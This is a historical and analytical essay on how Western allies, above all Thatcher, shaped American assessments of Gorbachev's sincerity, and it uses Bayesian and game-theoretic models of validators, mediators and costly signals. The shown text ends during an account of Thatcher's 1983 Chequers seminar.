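# How Thatcher, Kohl, Mitterrand and NATO shaped American judgments of Gorbachev's sincerity

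## Why Washington found Gorbachev hard to judge

Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until it dissolved in December 1991. In his first years he proposed deep cuts in nuclear weapons and promised reform at home, and the United States had to decide how much of this to believe. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, had met him in December 1984, three months before he took power. She said publicly that the West could "do business" with him, and six days after the meeting she gave President Ronald Reagan her judgment in person. Helmut Kohl, the chancellor of West Germany, and François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of France, formed their own judgments. The allies also compared their assessments in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, where all members are represented and decide by consensus.

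George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wanted to talk to Moscow, but Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, expected little good from it. Robert McFarlane was national security adviser, the White House official who coordinates foreign and defense policy, from October 1983 to December 1985. Vice President George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989 and had to make up his own mind about Gorbachev. Geoffrey Howe was Thatcher's foreign secretary from June 1983, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher was Kohl's foreign minister.

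### The freeze of 1983 and the return to Geneva

The main dispute between East and West in 1983 was over missiles in Europe. From 1976 the Soviet Union had been replacing its older missiles aimed at NATO countries with the SS-20, a mobile weapon with three warheads that could reach most of Europe's NATO capitals within minutes. NATO responded in December 1979 by threatening to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all American, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Diplomats came to call weapons of this class intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF.

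Talks on the missiles opened in November 1981 and produced no agreement. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, blames Moscow. He argues in *The End of Détente and the Reformulation of American Strategy* that the Soviet leaders refused any concession that might undercut the European peace movements, which were trying to block the American missiles. Matlock helped run the policy he is defending, and he says little about Washington's own objections to the compromise that its negotiator, Paul Nitze, explored in 1982.

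In March 1983 Reagan made two speeches that further worsened relations. In the first he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In the second he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defence against ballistic missiles. Reagan disliked a doctrine that left him no answer to a nuclear attack except to kill Soviet civilians in return, and he hoped that a defence would make it possible to abolish the missiles. Soviet leaders also found it hard to judge American intentions. As the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown explains in *Political leadership in the Cold War's ending* (2020), they took SDI for an attempt to gain the capacity to strike first. Their fear had some logic, because a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American one.

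Then, in September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow first denied what had happened, then accused the United States of using the plane to spy. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to go ahead with the Pershing IIs, and the next day the Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984), the separate talks on long-range nuclear weapons stopped on 8 December and those on conventional forces in Europe a week later, neither with a date for resuming. In a confidential letter, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party told a fellow communist party that the United States had "unilaterally ruined" the Geneva talks.

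It took the two sides a year to return to arms talks. In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech calling for "a dialogue as serious and constructive as possible". Moscow wanted the new missiles out of Europe before it would discuss INF again. In June Moscow offered talks on space weapons alone, but Washington wanted to link them to cuts in nuclear arms. By the end of July the two sides could not agree even on a statement of what they would discuss. Reagan met Andrei Gromyko, the veteran Soviet foreign minister, in late September. On 22 November, after Reagan's re-election, the two governments announced that they would start negotiating again.

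Shultz and Gromyko settled the terms for new arms talks in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985. Their joint statement, which the State Department's Office of the Historian reprints in an *Editorial Note*, put space weapons, long-range missiles and INF into one negotiation, with all questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". That wording gave Moscow grounds to withhold missile cuts until it got limits on SDI. Reagan had instructed Shultz in writing a week earlier to protect SDI, so the two sides were already divided over the main issue when the talks began.

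US-Soviet arms talks opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, one day after the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, elected Gorbachev leader. He was the fourth Soviet leader in twenty-eight months. Leonid Brezhnev had died in November 1982 after eighteen years in power, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985.

### Three questions that Washington ran together

When American officials argued over whether to trust Gorbachev, they were often arguing about different questions. One was whether he was sincere. Another was whether he had the power to do what he said, since the party and the military might throw him out. A third was whether the Soviet Union would be a weaker or a stronger rival if he succeeded.

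Answering yes to one of these questions does little to answer the others. Dick Cheney, Bush's secretary of defense, predicted in 1989 that Gorbachev would fail and be replaced by someone "far more hostile" to the West, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cheney Predicts Gorbachev Will Fail, Be Ousted*. That forecast could be right even if Gorbachev was sincere. The CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989) likewise warned of trouble ahead for the Soviet Union whatever its leader intended.

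Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, worried that Gorbachev would succeed. Gates (1987) explained why in *Gorbachev's Gameplan*, a memorandum dated 24 November 1987, two weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty abolishing INF missiles. He accepted that great changes were under way and that Gorbachev was ready to agree to significant reductions in weapons. But he argued that Gorbachev wanted a long breathing space in which to rebuild the economy, and that the rebuilt country would be a "more competitive and stronger adversary". This concern did not depend on doubting what Gorbachev said about missiles.

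Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, held all three worries. *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*, published in The National Interest, quotes his later recollection that he had been "suspicious of Gorbachev's motives and skeptical of his prospects". He also thought that Gorbachev aimed to revitalise the Soviet Union so that it could compete with the West. These worries were compatible, but they supported different policies, so an official who said only that he distrusted Gorbachev left it unclear which policy he favoured. If Gorbachev was deceiving the West, Washington should sign nothing it could not check. If he was sincere but likely to fall, there was a case for signing quickly, while he was still in power.

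The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), compared the intelligence agencies' formal estimates with the reasoning of Reagan and his cabinet secretaries. She found that the agencies inferred Moscow's intentions mainly from what its forces could do. They were good at counting weapons, so they treated the weapons as evidence of aims. This made it hard to judge Gorbachev's sincerity, because he would have inherited the same arsenal whether or not he was sincere about reform.

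### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by June. The promise costs nothing, so a builder who plans to take the deposit and start three other jobs will make it as readily as one who plans to work on the kitchen every day. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Now suppose the builder is asked to sign a contract that takes £500 off the bill for every week past June. The builder with three other jobs will probably avoid signing, because the penalties could add up to a lot of money. Signing is a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. It does not guarantee that the kitchen will be finished on time, since a sincere builder may fall ill.

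Yarhi-Milo defines a state's action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely limits what the state can do later. She judges that Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 were not costly enough. American officials therefore had to judge him largely by his words for about two years. His costly actions began in 1987, when he accepted an INF treaty that required larger cuts from the Soviet side than from the American one. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that December he told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men.

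Officials in Washington also distrusted Soviet leaders from the start, so they could learn almost nothing about Gorbachev from his promises. At his first press conference as president, in January 1981, Reagan said that the Soviet leaders reserved the right "to lie, to cheat" in the cause of world revolution. In a letter to Thatcher three weeks before he first met Gorbachev, published as *President Reagan Discusses Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1985) listed six agreements that his government believed Moscow had broken and asked for British support in saying so at NATO.

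Major Soviet concessions did not settle the question of Gorbachev's sincerity either. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that neither the INF treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan showed that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989) showed that analysts were still divided in April 1989. Some thought Gorbachev's changes were largely tactical, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests. The estimate listed acts that would count as progress, including real liberalisation in Eastern Europe and the conversion of arms factories to civilian production.

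Presidents and prime ministers, meanwhile, also used their personal impressions, which, according to the theory, they should ignore. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders treat their impressions of a counterpart as credible signs of sincerity, alongside costly signals. Reagan, for example, repeatedly cited his private conversations with Gorbachev at four summits as a reason for believing him. Much of the evidence for this comes from Reagan's own speeches and memoirs, so it shows what he said had persuaded him, which may differ from what actually did. Still, people who worked with him describe the same habit.

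### Why there was so little contact

Reagan had no firsthand impression of Gorbachev until they met in November 1985, the first meeting between an American president and a Soviet leader since June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter shut the small American consulate in Kiev and let the agreement on cultural and educational exchanges lapse. Matlock, a critic of Soviet policy, thinks this hurt the United States more than Moscow, because exchanges were one of the few ways to reach Soviet intellectuals.

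At first Reagan wanted to rearm before negotiating, because he believed the United States was too weak to negotiate well. By early 1983 he had changed his mind about the timing. That February he met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to make clear that he wanted better relations, and he asked Moscow to let seven Pentecostal Christians leave the American embassy there, where they had taken refuge five years before. Within months they were free to emigrate. The White House spent the summer preparing for a possible meeting with Andropov, over the objections of officials who feared that a president at a summit would feel pressure to sign a bad agreement. The destruction of the Korean airliner ended those preparations, and Andropov died within six months.

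Senior American officials first met Gorbachev as leader in March 1985, when Bush and Shultz spoke with him for two hours at Chernenko's funeral. The Soviet minutes appear in the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), a collection of declassified documents. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Americans had left a "mediocre" impression, and he spoke very highly of his meeting with Thatcher. He and Reagan exchanged letters through the spring and summer. The letters were long and serious, but an insincere leader could have written the same things. Reagan did not meet Gorbachev until the Geneva summit, eleven months after Thatcher's first long conversation with him.

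### What a validator is

A validator is a third party, trusted by one side, who tells it whether to believe a rival's stated aims. Thatcher did this for Reagan. The role is easily confused with others that third parties play between enemies.

A mediator helps two sides reach terms. Both sides must accept the mediator, who need not have an opinion on whether either is honest. A validator needs the trust of only the side that is listening, and may have no terms to propose.

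A messenger carries words from one capital to another, as Dobrynin did in February 1983 when Reagan used him to reach Andropov. He has done his job even if the message turns out to be a lie. But a validator who vouches for a liar has made a mistake, and will find it harder to be believed next time.

Inspectors check facts under agreed rules, such as how many missiles stand at a base or whether a factory has closed. They can report that a government has kept a promise so far, but they cannot judge what it intends to do next year, which is the question a validator offers an opinion on.

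Thatcher did several of these jobs. Percy Cradock, her foreign policy adviser, thought she had grown too fond of Gorbachev. In a remark that Brown quotes, Cradock called her "a conduit from Gorbachev to Reagan", who was "selling him in Washington as a man to do business with". A conduit is a messenger, while selling is closer to what a validator does, though Cradock's verb suggests that he doubted her detachment. The difference matters in weighing her influence, because passing on Gorbachev's views about SDI gave Reagan no reason to think them sincere, whereas her own opinion of Gorbachev might have.

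### The main encounters, 1984 to 1989

- **16 December 1984:** Thatcher receives Gorbachev at Chequers, the prime minister's country house.
- **22 December 1984:** Thatcher reports to Reagan at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland.
- **March 1985:** Gorbachev takes office and meets Thatcher, Kohl, Mitterrand, Bush and Shultz around Chernenko's funeral in Moscow.
- **October 1985:** Gorbachev visits Mitterrand in Paris.
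- **19–21 November 1985:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet for the first time, in Geneva. Reagan then flies to Brussels to report to the North Atlantic Council.
- **11–12 October 1986:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik and come close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons.
- **15 November 1986:** Thatcher returns to Camp David.
- **March–April 1987:** Thatcher visits the Soviet Union.
- **8–10 December 1987:** Gorbachev visits Washington, where he and Reagan sign the INF treaty.
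- **May–June 1988:** Reagan visits Moscow.
- **October 1988:** Kohl visits Moscow.
- **7 December 1988:** Gorbachev announces troop cuts at the United Nations and meets Reagan and Bush in New York.
- **April 1989:** Gorbachev visits London.
- **June 1989:** Gorbachev visits Bonn.
- **2–3 December 1989:** Bush and Gorbachev meet off Malta, three weeks after the opening of the Berlin Wall.

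## When a third party's word should change a judgment

A third party's endorsement of a rival, like the rival's own assurances, is only words. Whether it should change the listener's mind depends on how likely the third party would be to say the same about a rival who was lying. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from new evidence, expresses this mathematically.

### What one endorsement is worth

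Write S for "the rival is sincere" and E for "the validator endorses him". The rule is

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

where the vertical bar means "given that". P(S) is the prior, the probability that the listener gave to sincerity before he heard from the validator. P(S | E) is the posterior, the probability he should give it afterwards.

Suppose the prior probability that a rival is sincere is 0.20, and the validator is a hawk with a long record of attacking the rival's system, as Thatcher had with communism. She would endorse a sincere rival with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. Out of a hundred rivals, twenty would be sincere, and she would endorse sixteen of them. She would also endorse eight of the eighty insincere ones. Sixteen of her twenty-four endorsements would be right, so her endorsement raises the probability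 that a rival is sincere from 0.20 to 16/24, or 0.67.

A dove, who thinks well of most people who talk about peace, endorses a sincere rival with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.7. She therefore endorses 19 of the 20 sincere rivals and 56 of the 80 insincere ones, so the posterior probability that a rival she endorses is sincere is 19/75, or about 0.25. She recognises more of the sincere rivals than the hawk does, but her endorsement changes the listener's judgment very little because he expected her to give it anyway.

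The weight of an endorsement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the speaker would endorse a sincere rival divided by the chance that he would endorse an insincere one. The ratio is 8 for the hawk and about 1.4 for the dove. A ratio of 1 gives the listener no reason to change his judgment, and a ratio below 1, as when he suspects that the speaker prefers frauds, makes the rival seem less sincere. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar reversal in elections, where negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion of that candidate.

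A refusal to endorse is also evidence. The hawk turns down seventy-six of the hundred rivals, only four of whom are sincere, so her refusal lowers the listener's estimated probability of sincerity from 0.20 to 0.05. The dove turns down twenty-five, one of whom is sincere, so her refusal lowers it to 0.04. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states the general principle that the posterior a listener expects on average must equal his prior. So if a validator's endorsement would raise the listener's belief in the rival's sincerity, her refusal must lower it.

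The example shows which probabilities to estimate. Real listeners have to guess them from what they know of the validator, and they usually have no earlier verdicts on similar rivals to check their guesses against.

### When a changed belief changes a decision

A listener can become more trusting and still do nothing differently. Suppose that cooperating with a sincere rival brings a gain G, cooperating with an insincere one brings a loss L, and refusing to cooperate brings neither. If p is the probability that the rival is sincere, cooperating is better on average than refusing when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or when p exceeds L/(L+G). With a loss of 3 and a gain of 2, the threshold is 0.6.

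The listener's probability that the other side is sincere is 0.67 after a hawk's endorsement, which is above the threshold for cooperating, but only 0.25 after a dove's, which is far below it. He should expect to gain about 0.3 if he cooperates on the hawk's word, and to lose about 1.7 if he cooperates on the dove's word alone.

The threshold falls when there is less to lose. If the loss were only 0.6, as it might be for a student exchange, the threshold would be 0.23 and the dove's word would be enough. The effect of an endorsement also depends on the official's prior. An official who starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.30 after hearing the hawk, and anyone who starts below about 0.16 stays under the original threshold of 0.6. Two officials can therefore hear the same endorsement, reason about it correctly, and reach opposite decisions.

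### Why a second endorsement may add nothing

Suppose a second hawk, as discerning as the first, also endorses the rival. Her judgment is independent if her mistakes are unrelated to the first hawk's, both when the rival is sincere and when he is not. If so, the listener can apply the likelihood ratio of 8 twice. The first endorsement moves the odds of sincerity from 4 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour, and the second moves them to 16 to 1 in favour, a posterior probability of 0.94.

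If the second hawk has only repeated what the first told her, the listener has learned nothing new and should stay at 0.67. Most real cases fall between pure repetition and independent judgment. If the second hawk copies the first half the time and makes up her own mind the other half, the listener's probability should rise to about 0.77.

Two validators can also share a mistake without speaking to each other. A rival who is good at charming visitors may give both the same performance, and both may have read the same intelligence reports beforehand. A listener who overlooks this will put his confidence at 0.94 when the evidence supports a figure much closer to 0.67.

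Sometimes a third party only repeats what the listener told her. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, notes that a third party's information counts as independent only if it came from someone other than the person she is advising. An ally who formed her view of Moscow from American briefings would be repeating Washington's own information, and Washington might mistake it for confirmation.

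### Why a biased adviser can be worth more than a neutral one

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert examined how a rational decision maker should use advice he knows to be imperfect. "Selective exposure", or favouring sources that share one's leanings, is usually considered a failing, but Calvert showed that it is rational in some reasonable circumstances. This is true even if biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind and has no value for its own sake.

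For example, suppose two advisers are about equally good at reading people but set different standards of proof. The even-handed one misjudges the same proportion of sincere and insincere rivals. The strict one needs much more evidence before she judges a rival sincere, so insincere rivals rarely fool her, but she rejects half of the sincere ones. The prior is again 0.20.

| Adviser | Chance of endorsing a sincere rival | Chance of endorsing an insincere rival | Posterior after a yes | Posterior after a no |
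|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Dove | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Even-handed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

If half of all rivals were sincere, the strict adviser would be wrong 27.5 per cent of the time and the even-handed adviser only 20 per cent. But only the strict adviser is worth consulting, because the listener already plans not to cooperate. A yes from the even-handed adviser leaves his estimate that the rival is sincere at 0.50, which is too low to change his mind. A yes from the strict adviser raises it above 0.6, which is high enough.

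Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that an adviser whose recommendation goes against her known bias alerts the leader to dangers in a policy before he adopts it, which a neutral adviser cannot do. Myers thinks this is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

A distrustful leader who listens only to strict advisers, however, will miss half his chances to deal with a sincere rival. A shared outlook is also not enough if the adviser knows nothing new. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, whose information may be redundant, and a better informed adviser with a stronger bias. In the model, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser, because doing so can keep the informed one truthful. If the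 informed adviser's bias grows large enough, the leader replaces her.

### What the validator wants the listener to do

All of this assumes that the validator reports what she believes, but she may instead say whatever will get the listener to act as she wishes. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) asks when a mediator in that position can be credible, beginning with the example of a mediator who failed.

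In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Thatcher sent a fleet to take them back. Alexander Haig, then the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have had reason to give it even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

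Kydd contrasts this with Kosovo in 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, to accept NATO's terms. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milosevic could believe a Russian who told him to take the threat of invasion seriously. The comparison is weaker than Kydd makes it, because Milosevic had more than Chernomyrdin's word to go on. NATO had been bombing Serbia for about three months by then, while Britain had at first only sent ships.

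In Kydd's model of this incentive, one side holds most of what is in dispute and does not know whether the other would find a war too costly to fight. A mediator receives a hint about this, which may be wrong, and advises the holder. The holder then makes an offer, which the other side can accept, reject peacefully or answer with war. If the mediator says the other side will not fight, the holder offers less, and war becomes more likely.

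Kydd's formulas, worked through with his own illustrative values, show how strong a mediator's incentive to lie can be. Suppose she gets a hint that the other side will probably not fight. The chance of war is 20 per cent if she reports this honestly and about 3 per cent if she lies. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always warn that the other side will fight, and the holder, knowing this, will ignore her.

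A mediator will be honest only if she cares about the holder getting good terms roughly as much as he does. With the same illustrative values, and the holder's own concern for the terms set at 1, a mediator who dreads war as much as he does will tell the truth if her concern is between about 0.8 and 1.4. If it is lower, she lies to keep the peace. If it is higher, she is, in Kydd's phrase, "more royalist than the king", and urges him to take risks he would refuse if he knew what she knows.

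Galtieri's question was whether Britain had the will to fight, but Reagan's question about Gorbachev was closer to the one in a later model by Kydd, *The Honest Broker* (2005). In that model, two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each fears that the other may prefer to exploit a partner. A mediator has seen some of their past behaviour and can vouch for either to the other. If she wants only to see them cooperate, she will vouch for anybody, so neither party should believe her. To be credible to both in a single encounter, she must be "exploitation averse", meaning that she prefers no deal to one in which one side cheats the other.

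A validator has an easier task than a mediator because she has to convince only one side. Kydd observes that a mediator who favours one party can still be honest to that party about the other, because she does not want her friend exploited. A validator endorses a rival only when she thinks the probability that he is sincere is above L/(L+G), where L is her loss if the listener is cheated and G is her gain if he cooperates with a sincere rival. If she would lose 3 and gain 2, her threshold is 0.6, which is where the listener would want it. If she would lose nothing, her threshold is zero and she endorses everyone. If she would lose 30, it is 0.94 and she may never endorse anyone, in which case the listener learns nothing from her refusals.

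An ally who depends on the listener for her defence partly meets this requirement, since a rival who deceived him would endanger her too. But she may also want to avoid a confrontation more than he does, particularly if the fighting would take place on her territory. The more that desire dominates, the more she resembles the mediator who only wants peace.

Reputation can make up for some misalignment. In a repeated version of the model, the parties never again use a mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats. Kydd finds that a mediator with enough future business at stake will tell the truth even if she is moderately biased. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), the published version, keeps a role for reputation. Kydd thinks Bill Clinton lacked this incentive to tell the truth when he mediated between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000, because a settlement would have brought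 him enormous rewards and he could not count on another chance of that size.

But a validator's reputation suffers only if she vouches for a liar and the listener cooperates, because then everyone finds out. If she wrongly calls a sincere rival a liar and the listener stays away, nobody learns of the mistake. In Kydd's repeated game, a mediator can be sure of keeping her job by warning against everyone. A validator who thinks mainly of her reputation will be too cautious, which makes her endorsements more informative and her warnings less informative.

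### Two replies to Kydd

Rauchhaus, using a model built partly on an early draft of Kydd's, concludes that impartial mediators will generally do better than biased ones. Most of the apparent disagreement with Kydd comes from how the two define impartiality. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care what the terms are. Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a settlement between the two on the table, so she does not want either side to get too much, and this gives her a reason to tell the truth. Kydd points out that the two results need not conflict, and that in both models a mediator who cares only about avoiding war is ineffective. A validator therefore needs a stake in the outcome, though she need not be a partisan.

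Kydd and Rauchhaus both assume that the mediator has some information of her own, and ask whether she will report it truthfully. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) challenge that assumption by asking where she got the information.

In their example, a country makes a single demand of an opponent who would suffer either a little or a lot from war. Both kinds of opponent would accept a small demand, but only one who would suffer a lot would accept a large one. The country does better on average with the large demand, even though it brings war half the time. An opponent who would suffer a lot wants to be taken for one who would suffer little, so the country cannot rely on what he says. A mediator who can learn the truth only by asking him does not solve this problem. If he expects her to pass on his answer and the country to believe it, he will lie to her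 for the same reason. He can safely tell her the truth if he knows that the country will not believe her, but then his answer does not change what the country does.

Fey and Ramsay prove that in a wide class of bargaining games, the parties could achieve anything a mediator achieves by talking directly. The result applies when each party's uncertainty is about the other's private costs, either party can reject a settlement, and the mediator has no rewards or punishments to offer. It holds whatever the mediator wants and however many trips she makes between the parties.

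This is a serious problem for anyone who vouches for a rival's sincerity. Fey and Ramsay list ideological commitments and personal preferences among the things an outsider can hardly learn unless the person chooses to reveal them. Their example of a mediator with real knowledge is Robert Gates, the CIA official who wrote about Gorbachev's game plan. In 1990 he brought the leaders of India and Pakistan American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither would gain from a war. He had evidence about the consequences of fighting but nothing comparable about what was in either leader's mind.

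The argument need not apply to a third party who vouches for a rival's sincerity if she has evidence besides his assurances. She may know how he behaved on an earlier issue, as Kydd assumes in *The Honest Broker*, or she may have sources close to him. Fey and Ramsay caution that the rival partly controls even past dealings, since he may have behaved well to impress her. A long conversation is harder to classify. It is cheap talk, but a rival who has to answer unexpected questions for several hours may reveal things he did not plan to.

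*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result by changing a different assumption. In its model, the parties do not fully know at the start what a settlement is worth to them, and private meetings with a mediator help them find out. The mediator's shuttling between them then always makes an efficient settlement possible. A new leader whose aims are still forming may fit this model better than Fey and Ramsay's. He would also be harder to vouch for, since he might sincerely want something different a year later.

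### Speaking to two audiences

When a prime minister says in public that she trusts a rival, both the rival and her ally hear it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a second audience makes a speaker more honest and when it makes her less so.

The speaker knows which of two things is true. For each audience and each possible truth, a number measures how much better off she is when that audience believes the truth than when it believes the opposite. She can be honest with one audience in private if both of its numbers are zero or more. She can be honest in public if, for each possible truth, the two audiences' numbers add up to zero or more.

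Suppose a validator gains 2 whenever her ally believes the truth about the rival. In private she will tell her ally the truth. If the rival is also listening, her payoff depends on what the truth is. If he is sincere, saying so pleases him and she gains another 1, for a total of 3. If he is insincere, telling the truth means calling him a liar, and she loses 3 because he will stop seeing her, for a total of −1. She will therefore praise him in public whatever she thinks, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Her ally should disregard what she says at a press conference and wait to hear from her in private.

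If she would lose only 1 from the rival's anger, the sums would be 3 and 1, and even her public praise would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, because her interest in being honest with one audience keeps her honest in front of the other. Discipline can also be mutual. A politician who wants everyone's vote might tell liberals he is liberal and conservatives he is conservative, and neither group should believe him. When he speaks to both groups at once, a claim that appeals to one puts off the other, so he may tell the truth.

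They mention summits as a case of subversion, because fully public negotiations might leave only "vacuous posturing". By the same reasoning, a validator's private report deserves more weight than her public one. This does not hold if she expects the private report to leak, because she is then addressing the rival too.

### What the statistics show about bias and knowledge

Scholars have tested these ideas on mediators, but mediators differ from validators in important ways, so the results are only indirect evidence about vouching.

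Studies disagree about whether biased mediators are more effective. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This result is equally consistent with Kydd's claim that parties make concessions on a friend's advice and Gelpi's own explanation that allies restrain each other. Rauchhaus used SHERFACS, a dataset that follows disputes through successive phases and ranks third parties' bias on a five-point scale, and found that impartial mediators generally did better. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues examined two centuries of disputes between states and found qualified support for Kydd, along with ways in which unbiased mediators can be credible. They argue, for instance, that democratic leaders risk more by deceiving the parties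 because a free press is more likely to expose them.

*Leanings and Dealings* covers every civil war that an international organisation mediated between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed disinterested. A mediator with friends on each side has a stake in the conflict but no overall leaning, so she doesn't fit well on a scale from biased to impartial. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* uses the political scientist Burcu Savun's distinction between absolute bias, which is a mediator's leaning towards one side taken alone, and relative bias, which compares her ties to both.

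The evidence on knowledge is more consistent. Savun (2008), whose results Fey and Ramsay report, scored mediators by their diplomatic missions in the disputing countries, their trade with those countries and their alliances. Her model predicts success for 1.4 per cent of mediators with no such links and 39.7 per cent of those with the most. But embassies, trade and alliances also give a mediator influence, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020), a study of peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, likewise found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties made a significant difference.

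Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem by returning to SHERFACS, which covers 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. They separated go-betweens who acted before any third party had done fact-finding from mediators who arbitrated or brought about negotiations. Arbitration and conciliation made a dispute significantly more likely to end (coefficient 0.68, standard error 0.33), while the effect of go-betweens was not significant (coefficient 0.39, standard error 0.46). They take this as support for the theorem, but the estimate for go-betweens is so imprecise that it does little to distinguish no effect from an effect as large as arbitration's.

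They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students at the University of Maryland negotiated a simulated border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Pairs with a mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one, whether the mediator merely relayed messages or could offer rewards or impose penalties. Only the second kind of mediator improved the terms, and the first kind may have made them worse.

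### Five conditions for a useful validator

Taken together, the models and the tests suggest five things to look for in anyone who vouches for a rival.

- Access: she has dealt with the rival directly, at length, and on subjects where he could not simply recite a prepared position. A validator without access has little to tell the listener that he does not already know.
- Competence: she can tell a sincere rival from an insincere one. If she would endorse both equally often, her likelihood ratio is 1 and her honesty does not help.
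- Shared interests with the listener: she loses when the rival deceives him and gains when he cooperates with a rival who is sincere, in roughly the proportions that he does. Wanting peace is not enough.
- Independence: her evidence goes beyond the rival's own assurances and the listener's own briefings, and she has not borrowed her verdict from another validator.
- A reputation to lose: she will need the listener to believe her again, and later events will show whether she was right.

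## How Thatcher reached her verdict, 1983 to 1984

Thatcher came late to talking to Soviet leaders. After the invasion of Afghanistan her government avoided high-level contact with Moscow, and when Brezhnev died in November 1982 she stayed away from his funeral, against the wishes of her foreign secretary, Francis Pym. But she did argue about the Soviet Union with people who knew it. In *Gorbachev and Thatcher*, Braithwaite, who later became ambassador in Moscow, remembers a February 1980 meeting with Foreign Office officials that she opened with "a fierce monologue about the Soviet threat". She began to listen when a diplomat newly back from Moscow described the country's economic and social troubles, and she remarked that such a system seemed bound to collapse before long. Braithwaite and other officials answered that it might instead become more democratic, though not easily while the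 Communist Party and its apparatus of repression were intact.

Thatcher's informal advisers outside government mostly thought that the Soviet Communist Party could never produce a reformer. Brown writes in *Margaret Thatcher and Perceptions of Change in the Soviet Union* that they placed what hope they had in dissidents, religious believers and national minorities. He knows of no evidence that Thatcher thought differently before 1983.

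### The seminar of September 1983

In 1983 two of her Downing Street officials, John Coles and Sir Anthony Parsons, persuaded her to review foreign policy, mainly East-West relations. The Foreign Office proposed a list of participants drawn largely from its own staff. In *Cold War*, an extract from her memoirs, Thatcher (1993) reprints her reply, which said in part, "More than half the people on the list know less than I do." The Foreign Office feared that she would fill the meeting with her political friends. She approved eight outside specialists, seven of them university teachers. They met her at Chequers on 8 September, together with Howe, the defence secretary Michael Heseltine, the junior Foreign Office minister Malcolm Rifkind and several officials.

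The academics were bolder than the officials about how far the Soviet Union might change. Alec Nove of Glasgow wrote his paper on the economy as an imaginary report by a provincial party boss, who respectfully warns his superiors that the economy is failing. Brown, who wrote the paper on the political system, called Gorbachev the best-educated member of the Politburo and "probably the most open-minded". Bullard (1993), in *Judges of history in the making*, recalls that the academics also foresaw sweeping economic reform and even political reform from inside the party. They advised identifying the key figures and broadening contacts.

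Julian Bullard, who attended as an official, wrote his account ten years later, when the outcome was known. He wrote that Brown had predicted Gorbachev would soon replace Andropov, though Chernenko came next. In Brown's own account, he named Gorbachev only as a likely future leader.

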